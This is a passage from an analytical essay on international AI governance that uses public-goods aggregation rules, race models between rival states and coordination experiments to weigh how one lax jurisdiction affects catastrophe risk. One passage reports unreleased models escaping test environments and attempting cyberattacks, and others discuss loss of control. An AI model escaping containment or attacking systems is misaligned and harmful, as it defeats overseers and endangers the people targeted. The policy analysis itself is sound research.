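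Safety research can contribute to this spread. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which research on safety measures may also advance capabilities. Better tools for understanding how a model works, for example, might help developers both supervise it and build a stronger one. If a published method halved u in a lax country but doubled c, the country's risk would not change. Blomquist and colleagues consider some work easier to share safely, including monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms. They find alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, harder to separate from capability.

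### Time

Lax jurisdictions usually acquire a capability later than the leaders, which gives everyone else a chance to prepare. Suppose the lax jurisdiction gets a dangerous system T months after the leader, and a defence takes D months to develop and deploy, counting from the leader's breakthrough. If D is greater than T, the world is exposed to the lax jurisdiction's system for D − T months.

If an open-weight model of similar ability follows the leading model after a lag of 12 months, and the defence takes 18 months, the exposure lasts six months. At a risk of 20% a year, the chance of catastrophe in that time is 10.6%. If theft shortens the lag to six months, the exposure lasts a year and the chance rises to 20%. If the defence is ready within the original 12 months, the lax jurisdiction adds no risk. Finishing the defence a month earlier shortens the exposure by as much as lengthening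 the lag by a month, so the lag is as important as the speed of safety research.

This argument works best for defences that potential victims can apply themselves. If protection depends on a safety method that the lax jurisdiction refuses to use, exposure begins when its developers catch up and continues indefinitely. If the annual chance of catastrophe is 20%, the cumulative chance reaches 67% after five years.

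The leader also runs a risk during the delay, because nobody has yet built a defence against its system. A long lead is valuable only if the leader is careful and uses some of the time for protection.

### Correlated failures

Failures in different jurisdictions are probably not independent, because developers in different countries train similar systems on similar data and borrow each other's techniques. If the failures were perfectly correlated, the nine strict jurisdictions would fail only when the lax one did. The total risk would then equal the lax jurisdiction's 20%, and further improvement by the nine would not change it. In this case, the product formula reduces to the pure weakest-link rule.

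A milder form of correlation comes from shared ignorance about how hard advanced AI is to control. Suppose it is equally likely to prove easy or hard. If it is easy, no jurisdiction fails. If it is hard, each strict jurisdiction has a 2% risk and the lax one 40%. Averaged over the two cases, each strict jurisdiction's risk is still 1% and the lax one's 20%, but the total risk falls from 26.9% to 25.0% because more of the failures happen together.

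Safety engineers usually worry about correlated failures, which increase the risk of catastrophe when safeguards back each other up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where a catastrophe requires all ten to fail. The risk is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated, since nine of the techniques then add no protection. Jurisdictions generally don't back each other up in this way, because strict rules in one country don't stop an AI system that has already escaped control in another.

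Correlation between the layers of protection within a jurisdiction therefore raises pᵢ, whereas correlation between jurisdictions lowers the total for any given set of pᵢ. A flaw common to all safety techniques would have both effects, and in these examples the harmful effect is much larger. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that many techniques share the same weaknesses. One of these is that developers may be unwilling to accept the "safety tax", the extra money or lost performance involved in making a system safe.

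AI models seem to make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 349 models and the other from 71. When two models in the smaller collection both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. In the larger collection, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and used different designs.

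This is only indirect evidence about catastrophes. Kim and colleagues' main measure shows how often two models agree when both are wrong, but the product formula depends on how often both are wrong at the same time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. However, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard, so how much agreement counts as excess depends on how one expects independent models to behave.

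In AI safety, failures can coincide because a problem is too hard for everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that a model's maker and architecture are poor predictors of whether it will fail independently. The same is probably true of the country where it was made. If failures are positively correlated, the total risk in the ten-jurisdiction example is between 20% and 26.9%, and the lax jurisdiction matters more relative to the others than it does under the product formula.

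### How one party's laxity affects the others

The formula takes each jurisdiction's risk as fixed. Kunreuther and Heal ask how the risk from one party changes another's willingness to take precautions, a problem they call interdependent security. Their main example is airline baggage. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 began its journey in Malta, and nobody inspected the bag when it changed planes at Frankfurt and Heathrow.

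In a numerical example, two airlines each stand to lose 1,000 if a bomb destroys a plane. An airline without screening has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane and a 10% chance of transferring one that destroys the other airline's plane. Screening costs 185 and catches bombs in bags checked in by the airline's own passengers, but not in bags transferred from the other airline.

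Screening bags costs an airline 185. It removes an expected loss of 200 if the other airline also screens, but only 180 if the other doesn't, because one time in ten a transferred bomb would destroy the plane anyway. Each airline therefore screens if it expects the other to, and otherwise doesn't. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to screen, at a cost of 185 each, and also for neither to screen, with an expected loss of 280 each.

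In interdependent security, care by one party makes care by the others more worthwhile, whereas under the summation rule one party's effort makes another's less necessary, which encourages free-riding. The incentive to take care weakens as the number of careless parties grows. For airlines it levels off, since a bag can be transferred to only one other plane. Kunreuther and Heal note that it approaches zero in a computer network, where a single infected machine can compromise all the others. If an airline in the example had nine careless neighbours, each with an independent 10% chance of destroying its plane, screening would be worth only 77.

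An AI catastrophe that harms everybody is closer to the computer network. In the ten-jurisdiction example, a strict jurisdiction that eliminated its own risk would lower the total risk by 0.91 percentage points if all the others were at 1%, but by 0.74 points if the lax one were at 20%. One lax jurisdiction therefore makes everyone else's precautions about a fifth less valuable, which is hardly a reason for the others to give up. If the lax jurisdiction's risk were 80%, however, their precautions would lose about four-fifths of their value, and a government could reasonably question whether to take them.

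Kunreuther and Heal also look for ways to tip a group from the bad equilibrium to the good one. If a subsidy of 10 cut one airline's cost to 175, that airline would screen its bags whatever the other did, and it would then be worthwhile for the other to screen too. Together the two would save 190. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther 2003) extends the analysis to parties that differ. Tipping cannot work on a party whose cost is above 200, because it would refuse to screen even if everyone else did. A jurisdiction that doubts AI is dangerous at all may be in this position.

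Some parties can protect themselves from their neighbours. When Kunreuther and Heal were writing, the Israeli airline El Al was the only one that screened bags transferred from other airlines.

### Honest mistakes

A jurisdiction can cause a catastrophe without being careless or selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several parties who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. Each party estimates the value of the action and goes ahead if its estimate is positive. Because one party is enough, whether the action happens depends on the most optimistic party's estimate.

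Suppose the open-weight release of a powerful model has a true value of −1. Each government's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the release beneficial. The chance that at least one of N governments makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − 0.16)ᴺ, the product formula with equal risks. This chance is about 50% with four governments and 82% with ten.

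All these governments have the same standards, so there is no laxest jurisdiction to correct. The danger grows with the number of parties able to act. AI Safety Fundamentals similarly warns, in an introduction to AI governance, that a single influential actor with good intentions may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Telling companies to obey national law doesn't solve the problem because, as Bostrom and colleagues note, the decision then passes to the country whose authorities think best of the action. Requiring unanimous consent instead gives the decision to the most pessimistic party and blocks too many good projects. An AI treaty that needed every state's ratification would have this weakness.

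Sharing evidence works much better in the model. If the ten governments averaged their independent estimates and acted on the result, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 82% to less than 0.1%. If they can't communicate, each can still allow for the likelihood that its estimate is the most optimistic. In a version where the true value is also uncertain, Bostrom and colleagues find that four parties should each act only if their own estimate exceeds 1, whereas a lone party would need only a positive estimate.

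*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, objects that unilateral action has mostly turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues had conceded that the historical support for their principle is uncertain, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong. They suggest that people remember unilateral successes better than failures, and that earlier societies may have been too hostile to dissent, so that a bias towards unilateral action was a useful correction. The objection has some force against a general rule of conformity, but much less for irreversible AI releases, where one bad decision could outweigh many good ones.

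### Attackers who choose their target

Suppose someone wants to obtain a dangerous model, has time for only one attempt, and would succeed 1% of the time in each of the nine strict jurisdictions and 20% of the time in the lax one. An attacker who picked a jurisdiction at random would have a 2.9% chance of success. One who knew which jurisdiction was lax would have a 20% chance, and improvements in the strict jurisdictions would not change that, as under the weakest-link rule.

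Tightening the lax jurisdiction would help only until another became the easiest target. If an attacker had a 15% chance of success in a second lax jurisdiction, cutting the chance in the first from 20% to 1% would lower the attacker's best chance only to 15%. A campaign to tighten the laxest jurisdiction may therefore have to tighten several in turn.

Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, study a game in which the attacker hits only the least protected party. Each party wants to be slightly better protected than the weakest, so they all keep spending more, until protection is so expensive that one of them would do better to give it up and accept being the target. When the attacker is certain to succeed against the weakest party, no set of choices is stable unless the parties randomize. In nearly all the cases studied, the parties together spend more on protection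 than is best for the group.

The waste can be large. Suppose there are ten parties, the target's expected loss is 10, nobody can buy insurance, and full protection costs more than 10. In equilibrium, each party's expected cost is 10, the same as if it were unprotected and certain to be the target. The group's expected cost is 100, and 90 of that is spending on protection that only moves the attack to someone else. The group would do best to leave one party exposed and have the others spend almost nothing. Grossklags and colleagues suggest using a decoy computer, known as a honeypot, as the exposed party.

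AI misuse resembles this game when an attacker chooses where to get a model, but the results differ because the victims may live anywhere. A strict country gains little from diverting a thief to a lax country if the thief can then use the stolen model against it. It therefore benefits from better protection of the weakest target, whereas each party in the game is content for someone else to be attacked. The game fits better when only the target is harmed, as when criminals steal from the least protected bank.

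### Which rule fits which danger

Blomquist and colleagues divide AI safety work among the three rules. They treat developing shared safety standards as a summation good, like the international effort to restrict ozone-damaging chemicals in aerosols. They apply the weakest-link rule to basic safety capabilities and monitoring, since unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone, just as a disease can spread from a country with poor surveillance. They apply the best-shot rule to breakthroughs in making systems more robust or in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check how a system will behave.

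This division of the work is useful, but a single danger can involve all three kinds. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that calling AI safety a global responsibility may weaken the accountability of the few companies and states that create most of the risk. The product formula supports this warning, because jurisdictions without capable systems contribute almost nothing to the total.

Sorting by type of failure gives a less tidy picture:

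| Type of failure | Closest rule | Reason | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over an AI system | Best-shot for finding a method of control, close to weakest-link for using it | One uncontrolled system could harm everyone, and every capable developer has to apply the method | The most advanced developers may fail first, even under strict rules |
| Misuse of released or stolen model weights | Weakest-link | Attackers can choose the least protected model, and nobody can recall the copies | The least protected model may be too weak to matter, or defences may arrive before a stronger one spreads |
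| Cyberattack | Between summation and best-shot | Damage accumulates over many attacks, and one published repair can protect users everywhere | Users may install repairs too slowly, and one weak network may give access to many others |
| Biological misuse | Weakest-link | One release of a contagious pathogen could reach every country | An attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, and a good vaccine would be a best-shot defence |

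The risk of a biological attack depends heavily on the obstacles an attacker still faces after obtaining a model. If making a pathogen still takes rare skills, a model without safeguards raises the risk only a little. Screening DNA orders could be another obstacle, but an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so this protection also tends towards the weakest-link rule. A vaccine that arrives in time avoids this problem because each country can use it regardless of what others do.

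Loss of control is the hardest of these risks to classify. If the danger comes mainly from frontier systems, it depends on the few jurisdictions that host the leading developers, and laxity elsewhere matters little until developers there catch up. If systems well behind the frontier are also dangerous, more developers can build them, and the laxest of those developers matters more. A leading developer might use its AI systems to contain a dangerous one that someone else builds later, but only if it has first learned to control its own.

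## Models of rival states and the ways to move a lax one

A government may regulate its AI developers lightly because it fears that a rival state will get a powerful system first. The probability models treated each jurisdiction's risk as given, so they left out this motive. In a race model, each state chooses how much risk to run, and extra safety lowers its chance of winning.

### Trading safety for speed

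*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager 2023) models two states that compete to deploy a dangerous new technology, such as an advanced AI system. Each state has a fixed research capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. If a state wins, its technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally. Safety takes resources away from speed, so a state's performance in the race is its capability minus s.

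A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins without one. The parameter η measures enmity, from close to 0 for allies to 1 for states that consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Winning also takes luck. A state that leads by d in performance wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 5, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50. Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear.

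If two states, J and K, have equal capabilities and both know it, each reduces safety until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the greater chance of disaster. Each therefore chooses a safety level of s = 2/(mη), or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With η at 0.5, both choose full safety when m is 4, but the chance of disaster is 20% when m is 5 and 60% when m is 10.

Emery-Xu and colleagues see this pattern in the race for the atomic bomb. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American spending then rose steeply. The project went ahead with its first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

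### Whose safety counts

In the races described so far, only the winner's safety matters, but Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous too. Overall safety is then γ times the winner's level plus 1 − γ times the loser's, with γ ranging from 0.5 to 1. In all the cases they study, giving the loser more weight makes the race more dangerous. For J and K, with m at 5 and η at 0.5, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 reduces each state's safety from 0.8 to 0.6 and raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%.

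This is partly because some of the benefit of each state's care now goes to its rival's project, the usual problem with public goods. The loser is also likely to be the less capable state, which may have skipped more precautions to keep up.

This is close to asking which aggregation rule holds, except that the weight goes to the state that loses the race, whether or not it was the less careful one. At γ = ½ the rule is a plain average, which behaves like summation. A true weakest-link rule would give a different result. If only the lower of the two safety levels counted, and everything else stayed the same, J and K could both choose full safety and neither would gain by cutting corners. They could also get stuck at any lower level, including zero, as Hirshleifer's islanders could. The finding is therefore evidence that a race becomes more dangerous when more states' conduct matters, but it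 doesn't show that the weakest-link rule is the most dangerous.

For AI, γ depends on what happens after one state wins the race. If the first state to build a very powerful system could stop others from deploying theirs, the other states' laxity would hardly matter. But if several states keep testing and deploying dangerous systems, as seems more likely at present, γ is well below 1.

### What rivals know about each other

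Information about a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. A state that learns it is far ahead can be careful without much risk of losing, and one that learns it is far behind may stop competing. Two states that learn they are close have a strong reason to cut corners on safety. In a simulation with η at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than secrecy when m was below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

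The missile race of the 1950s shows the danger of secrecy. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of factories turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up. The US Air Force believed the country was far behind, so the United States built faster, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Sputnik shows the danger of openness between closely matched rivals, because the Soviet launch was public and the United States hurried to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each combination of secrecy and distance between rivals, so the cases illustrate their model but are a weak test of it.

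The size of the lead matters most in a very decisive race, where the leader's safety level approaches its lead in capability divided by η if both capabilities are public. If η is 0.5, a lead of 0.25 gives a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 0.5 gives full safety. A government that wants its developers to be careful therefore has some reason to want them well ahead.

### When a laggard gambles

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model the race over many periods, so a state can wait until it understands the technology better. Each of two states has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, with a fixed chance of rising one level after each period. In every period it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, at level 2, deploy a weaker version it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster.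 At level 3 the technology is safe and certain to work. If both states deploy, the one with the more powerful version gets the first chance to win or to cause a disaster.

The winner gets 0, the loser gets −η, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. These are the earlier payoffs shifted down by 1.

In a simplified case, a laggard has one last chance to deploy a risky technology before the leader is certain to win. If it deploys, it has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, a 39% chance of winning, and a 50% chance of losing anyway. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1 and losing the race as a loss of η, the laggard's expected loss is 0.11 + 0.5η if it deploys and η if it waits, so it deploys if η is above 0.22. If poorer technology gave it only a 4% chance of winning, with the same chance of disaster, it would deploy only if η were above 0.73.

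In the full model, a laggard may still catch up, which gives it another reason to wait, but the pattern is similar. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that a laggard holds back if enmity is moderate or its technology is weak, and gambles if enmity is high and its technology is fairly good. In the second case, catching up lowers the shared risk because the laggard can then get the same performance from a version it understands better.

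This seems to contradict Emery-Xu and colleagues, who find that a close race is dangerous when capabilities are known. The results differ because Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that capability only helps a state win, although a state that is ahead can give up some of its lead to be safer. Stafford and colleagues assume that more knowledge makes any given version of the technology safer. Real AI research probably both helps a state win and makes the technology safer, so we can't use either model to judge whether a narrow gap between the United States and China is good or bad without estimating how much developers learn about safety as they advance.

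Stafford and colleagues also find that a safety improvement can increase risk. In one example, with η at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the laggard waits, and above 20% the leader waits too. Reducing the chance of disaster from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy, making the race more dangerous overall. This qualifies the case for best-shot research, because a new safety method is certain to reduce risk only if states would have deployed the technology anyway, or if the method is good enough to outweigh their greater willingness to deploy. Developers have recently been releasing powerful models in quick succession, which suggests that the first condition may already hold for commercial AI, though perhaps not for military uses.

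### How companies respond to strict rules

The race models treat each state as a single decision-maker, but governments have to regulate companies that can move. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this as a three-step game in *AI regulation*. First, a government decides whether to regulate conduct on its territory. Companies then comply, withdraw from the market, or evade the rules by moving the regulated activity abroad while still serving domestic customers. If they evade, the government can tolerate this or extend its law to conduct abroad.

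Suppose a company earns 100 in a country, complying with a regulation would cost it 30, and moving the regulated work abroad would cost 10. The company will evade the regulation by moving the work. If the government extends its law so that evasion carries an expected fine of 40, the company will comply. It will leave the market only if complying and evading both cost more than 100. The game can also end with some companies complying while others evade, or with no regulation because the government expects enforcement to cost more than it is worth.

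Companies that sell digital products can easily evade a country's rules. Google scanned books in the United States, where copyright law allowed it, and then offered the search service in Europe. An AI developer could also train a model under one country's rules and sell access to it in another. But Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond. The United States did respond in 2018, by requiring American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they stored it.

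When governments compete for companies, a company can share its gains from evasion with the country that takes it in, through jobs and exports, and so encourage that country to stay lax. Ireland's low taxes and light regulation are the example Lancieri and colleagues give. Four outcomes are possible worldwide:

| Outcome | When it is likely | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate local rules | Governments differ, but adapting products is cheap | Consumer protection |
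| Harmonized rules | Differences are costly, and governments can bridge them | Merger review |
| One strict jurisdiction's rules spread | Companies want a single product, and other governments don't object | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C after an EU rule |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules despite the cost | Online content rules |

For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect mostly fragmentation, with occasional cooperation. In a shorter account of the same game, they suggest that American deregulation in January 2025 may have encouraged companies to move to the United States. In this example, the lax jurisdiction that attracts developers is also the country with the most advanced ones.

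The game concerns harm to a country's own citizens, so it is of limited use for studying catastrophe. A chatbot company that withdraws from a country no longer harms people there, but a frontier developer that withdraws can still cause a catastrophe elsewhere that reaches them. Withdrawal therefore looks like successful enforcement in the game, but it may leave the strict country with the same danger and less influence over it.

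### Is strictness by one state futile?

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, accepts rules on how people use AI within a country, but argues that no country can limit the development of more capable systems by acting alone. On this view, regulation that slows the West without slowing others is worse than futile, because it gives up the West's lead. Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one forecasting the weather. States break agreements when compliance becomes too burdensome, and AI offers military power as well as wealth. AI could also improve medicine and speed up research, so Koonin expects that voters won't support restraint for long.

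American officials made a similar argument in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said laboratories should be accountable but that staying ahead of China was important (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "strong and smart" president (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026).

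We can test the claim of futility with the race between J and K, keeping m at 5 and η at 0.5. The table compares the outcomes when K adjusts to J's conduct and when K stays lax whatever J does.

| Case | J's safety | K's safety | Chance that J wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each responds to the other | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% | 20% |
| J commits to full safety, K responds | 1.00 | 0.95 | 44% | 3% |
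| K stays at 0.40, J responds | 0.51 | 0.40 | 36% | 56% |
| K stays at 0.40, J commits to full safety | 1.00 | 0.40 | 5% | 57% |

If K responds, J's strictness is useful. K has less need to hurry against a slower rival, and it minds losing less because J's system would be safe. J wins less often, but its payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

If K doesn't respond, Koonin is right. J's strictness doesn't improve safety, because it makes the careless state almost certain to win. J's best reply to a lax rival is to become laxer, so one state's laxity can spread. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same when a democracy races an autocracy that cares less about a disaster.

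The dispute is therefore about whether a rival would respond, which depends on what it can see and what it fears. Koonin writes that compliance by open societies would be "genuine and observable", and sees this as a disadvantage because authoritarian states could cheat unseen. In the race, being observable is partly an advantage, since K can relax only if it knows that J has slowed down. J's commitment must also be hard to reverse, because K would have much less reason to relax if J's next president could cancel the policy.

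More enmity makes the bargain worse for J. With η at 1 and m at 10, a commitment by J to full safety still cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 17%, but J then wins only one race in eight. Third countries would welcome such a commitment, though J's government would find it very hard to defend at home.

Koonin's recommendation that the United States keep its lead is also hard to reconcile with Koonin's description of the knowledge needed as public and the computing power as commercially available. If that description is right, a lead can't last long. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes this the main objection to what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He disputes the three assumptions behind that belief: that a lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation a good deal, and that winning without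 safeguards makes a country more secure. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

That figure comes from early 2025 and measures performance, not the power that a lead confers. If a lead is soon lost and worth little, η is low and states have little reason to cut corners. But if a government believes that being first by a few months would be decisive, a narrow gap makes it hurry. Abiri's evidence is therefore stronger against deregulating to gain a lasting commercial advantage than against deregulating because a government expects a single breakthrough to settle the contest. His evidence that regulation can encourage innovation comes largely from environmental law and may not apply to a rule that delays training.

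Amodei's position lies between these. In November 2026 his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The models of rival states support such a delay if the country's lead is longer than the delay and developers use the time to make their systems safer. A country that waited 90 days would still be first if it had been six months ahead, but not if it had been two months ahead.

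This condition is also why the proposal meets resistance in China. In the state-run *Global Times*, Qi cites Chinese experts who think Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China. Qi also describes Amodei's September letter as a way to protect the American lead. The experts warn that such thinking could split the global AI supply chain. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance.

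Whatever Amodei's motives, the objection makes sense in the models. An agreement that freezes both countries in their present positions leaves the laggard with the loser's payoff, so it has little reason to sign unless it gets something else. One weakness in the American officials' argument is that it treats China as the laxer party. China has binding national rules for public AI services and the United States does not, so each government can plausibly regard the other as the careless one.

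### Changing a rival's incentives

Several proposals would discourage laxity or encourage restraint. The size of the incentive they need depends on how fierce the race is. Suppose J and K have agreed on full safety. In the moderate race, with m at 5 and η at 0.5, K would gain only 0.003 by cheating, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1, so almost any penalty would deter it. In the fierce race, with m at 10 and η at 1, K would gain 0.20. If J had only an even chance of noticing the cheating, the penalty would have to be 0.41 to deter K.

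**Certification.** Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an international organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, not companies, as meeting agreed standards of oversight. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states specialized chips. In the regulatory game, a company that moved to a lax country would lose access to certified states' markets, which would give that country a reason to tighten its rules. This should work well on small countries that want to attract AI companies, but less well on a great power with a large home market. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, and the fiercest race may be military.

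**Chip controls** limit a rival's capability without changing its rules. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. *The Business Times* reported in November, from unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. Such a delay would give others more time to prepare defences. The report is also evidence against Koonin's view that computing power offers no point of control, although Koonin rightly notes that countries have evaded earlier export controls through third countries.

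The effect on safety is less certain. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a longer lead lets the leader be more careful when capabilities are public. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard that falls far enough behind gives up, but one only somewhat behind may gamble. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group considers whether to make deals with China or enforce the controls strictly, and expects a middle path. If Stafford and colleagues are right, the middle path could be the worst of the three, because it might leave China resentful and still capable.

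**Throttling for pacing.** Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China won't accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. It could, for example, threaten tighter chip controls and hold them back in return for Chinese restraint. Unlike controls already in force, a threat can succeed without being carried out. But China has to believe it, and carrying it out could be expensive for the United States too. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, warns that disentangling the semiconductor industry alone would hurt American companies and firms in countries close to the United States, above all Taiwan. A failed threat might also increase enmity, which never makes the race safer in either model.

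Under a **conditional treaty**, each side would promise to restrain its developers only while the other did the same. This addresses the fear of slowing down alone, but it doesn't solve the problem of detecting violations. In a fierce race, a cheat might win before the other side noticed. Koonin therefore favours narrow agreements, for example on AI that designs biological weapons or attacks the systems that control nuclear weapons. The historian Niall Ferguson, whose paper Koonin discusses, thinks the danger justifies a much broader US-China agreement on AI arms control.

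A treaty could also offer the laggard a share of the benefits. In the moderate race, if the loser could expect 60% of the value of winning instead of 50%, J and K would both choose full safety without any penalty. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest sharing technology, or paying laggards that have little chance of winning to stay out of the race. This extends the earlier case for paying a weak contributor, but here the payment reduces the fear of losing as well as the cost of safety. Sharing benefits would work badly between states that want AI mainly for power over each other, because they can't share that power.

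A conditional treaty that gives the lagging state some benefit comes closer than the other remedies to addressing both the American fear of slowing down alone and the Chinese fear of permanent second place. Trade measures could support such a treaty, but on their own they are more likely to sway small jurisdictions than the United States or China, the two that matter most.

### The US-China incident channel

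The September 2026 incident channel between the United States and China is a much weaker instrument. Such a channel can commit governments to tell each other when something has gone wrong. It doesn't set a safety standard, limit training, delay a release or penalize a state for being lax, so it doesn't change the payoffs in the race.

It could still reduce the danger in two ways. A prompt explanation might stop one government from mistaking an AI system's unauthorized cyberattack for a deliberate one. Goldstein and Salib describe real cases in which unreleased American models escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Reports of accidents could also persuade a doubtful government that the technology is dangerous, giving it its own reason to be careful. However, a report may reveal how capable a system is, which could make the other side hurry if the race is close and decisive.

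Neither government seemed ready to go much further that autumn. Both had rejected a slowdown before the meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping planned for 24 September. McFaul notes that Trump travelled to China on 18 November. Bloomberg reported that the next day he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", though he accepted that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

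## Laboratory experiments on weakest-link and best-shot games

The models so far assume that each party works out its best choice and expects the others to do the same. Since the 1980s economists have tested this by paying people, usually students, to play games in which their earnings depend on how their contributions combine. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, compared all three rules and found that people free-rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, as Hirshleifer's theory predicts. The results fitted the theory closely when players chose in turn, but players who chose at the same time made only partial progress towards the best outcome. Simultaneous choice is probably closer to AI regulation, since one government can rarely see how carefully another enforces its rules.

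### Large groups and pairs

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied the weakest-link rule. Each player chose an effort e from 1 to 7, without talking to the others, and earned in dollars

0.20m − 0.10e + 0.60,

where m was the smallest effort in the group. Everyone earned $1.30 if they all chose 7, and $0.70 if they all chose 1. Suppose that in a group of 15, fourteen people choose 7 and one chooses 3. The fourteen earn $0.50 each and the other earns $0.90. The experimenters then announced the smallest effort, so in the next round the fourteen would know that they had each wasted 40 cents.

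Any effort level is again an equilibrium if every player chooses it. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford 1991) describes what happened as the same people played several versions of the game, though some groups stopped before the later ones.

| Who played together | Cost of a unit of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole group of 14 to 16 | $0.10 | 72% reached the lowest effort within ten rounds |
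| Same group | Nothing | 96% reached the highest effort by the fifth round |
| Same group | $0.10 again | 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds |
| Pairs, same partner every round | $0.10 | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |
| Pairs, new partner every round | $0.10 | No clear trend |

Almost everybody chose 7 when effort was free, so the players evidently understood the game, but they couldn't be confident that the others would choose 7. If the only likely choices are 7 and 1, a player earns more from 7 only if there is a better than even chance that everyone else will choose it too. A single partner would have to be more than 50% likely to choose 7, but each of fifteen others would have to be more than 95% likely to. When effort was free, 84% chose 7 in the first round, and even at that rate the chance that fifteen people would all do so is only about 7%.

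Large groups of identical parties therefore fail to find the best equilibrium, contrary to Hirshleifer's hope, at least when they can't communicate. Knowing more about who was at fault would probably not have helped them. In a few sessions the experimenters announced everyone's effort instead of only the smallest, and Crawford judges that this made little difference.

Only a few states host frontier developers, so the pairs may be the better comparison. But pairs with changing partners did much worse than fixed pairs, so small numbers alone were not enough. A player with a fixed partner can choose 7 at a loss for a round or two to encourage the partner to do the same. The United States and China are a fixed pair, although a government might find it hard to accept a loss for long enough to persuade the other.

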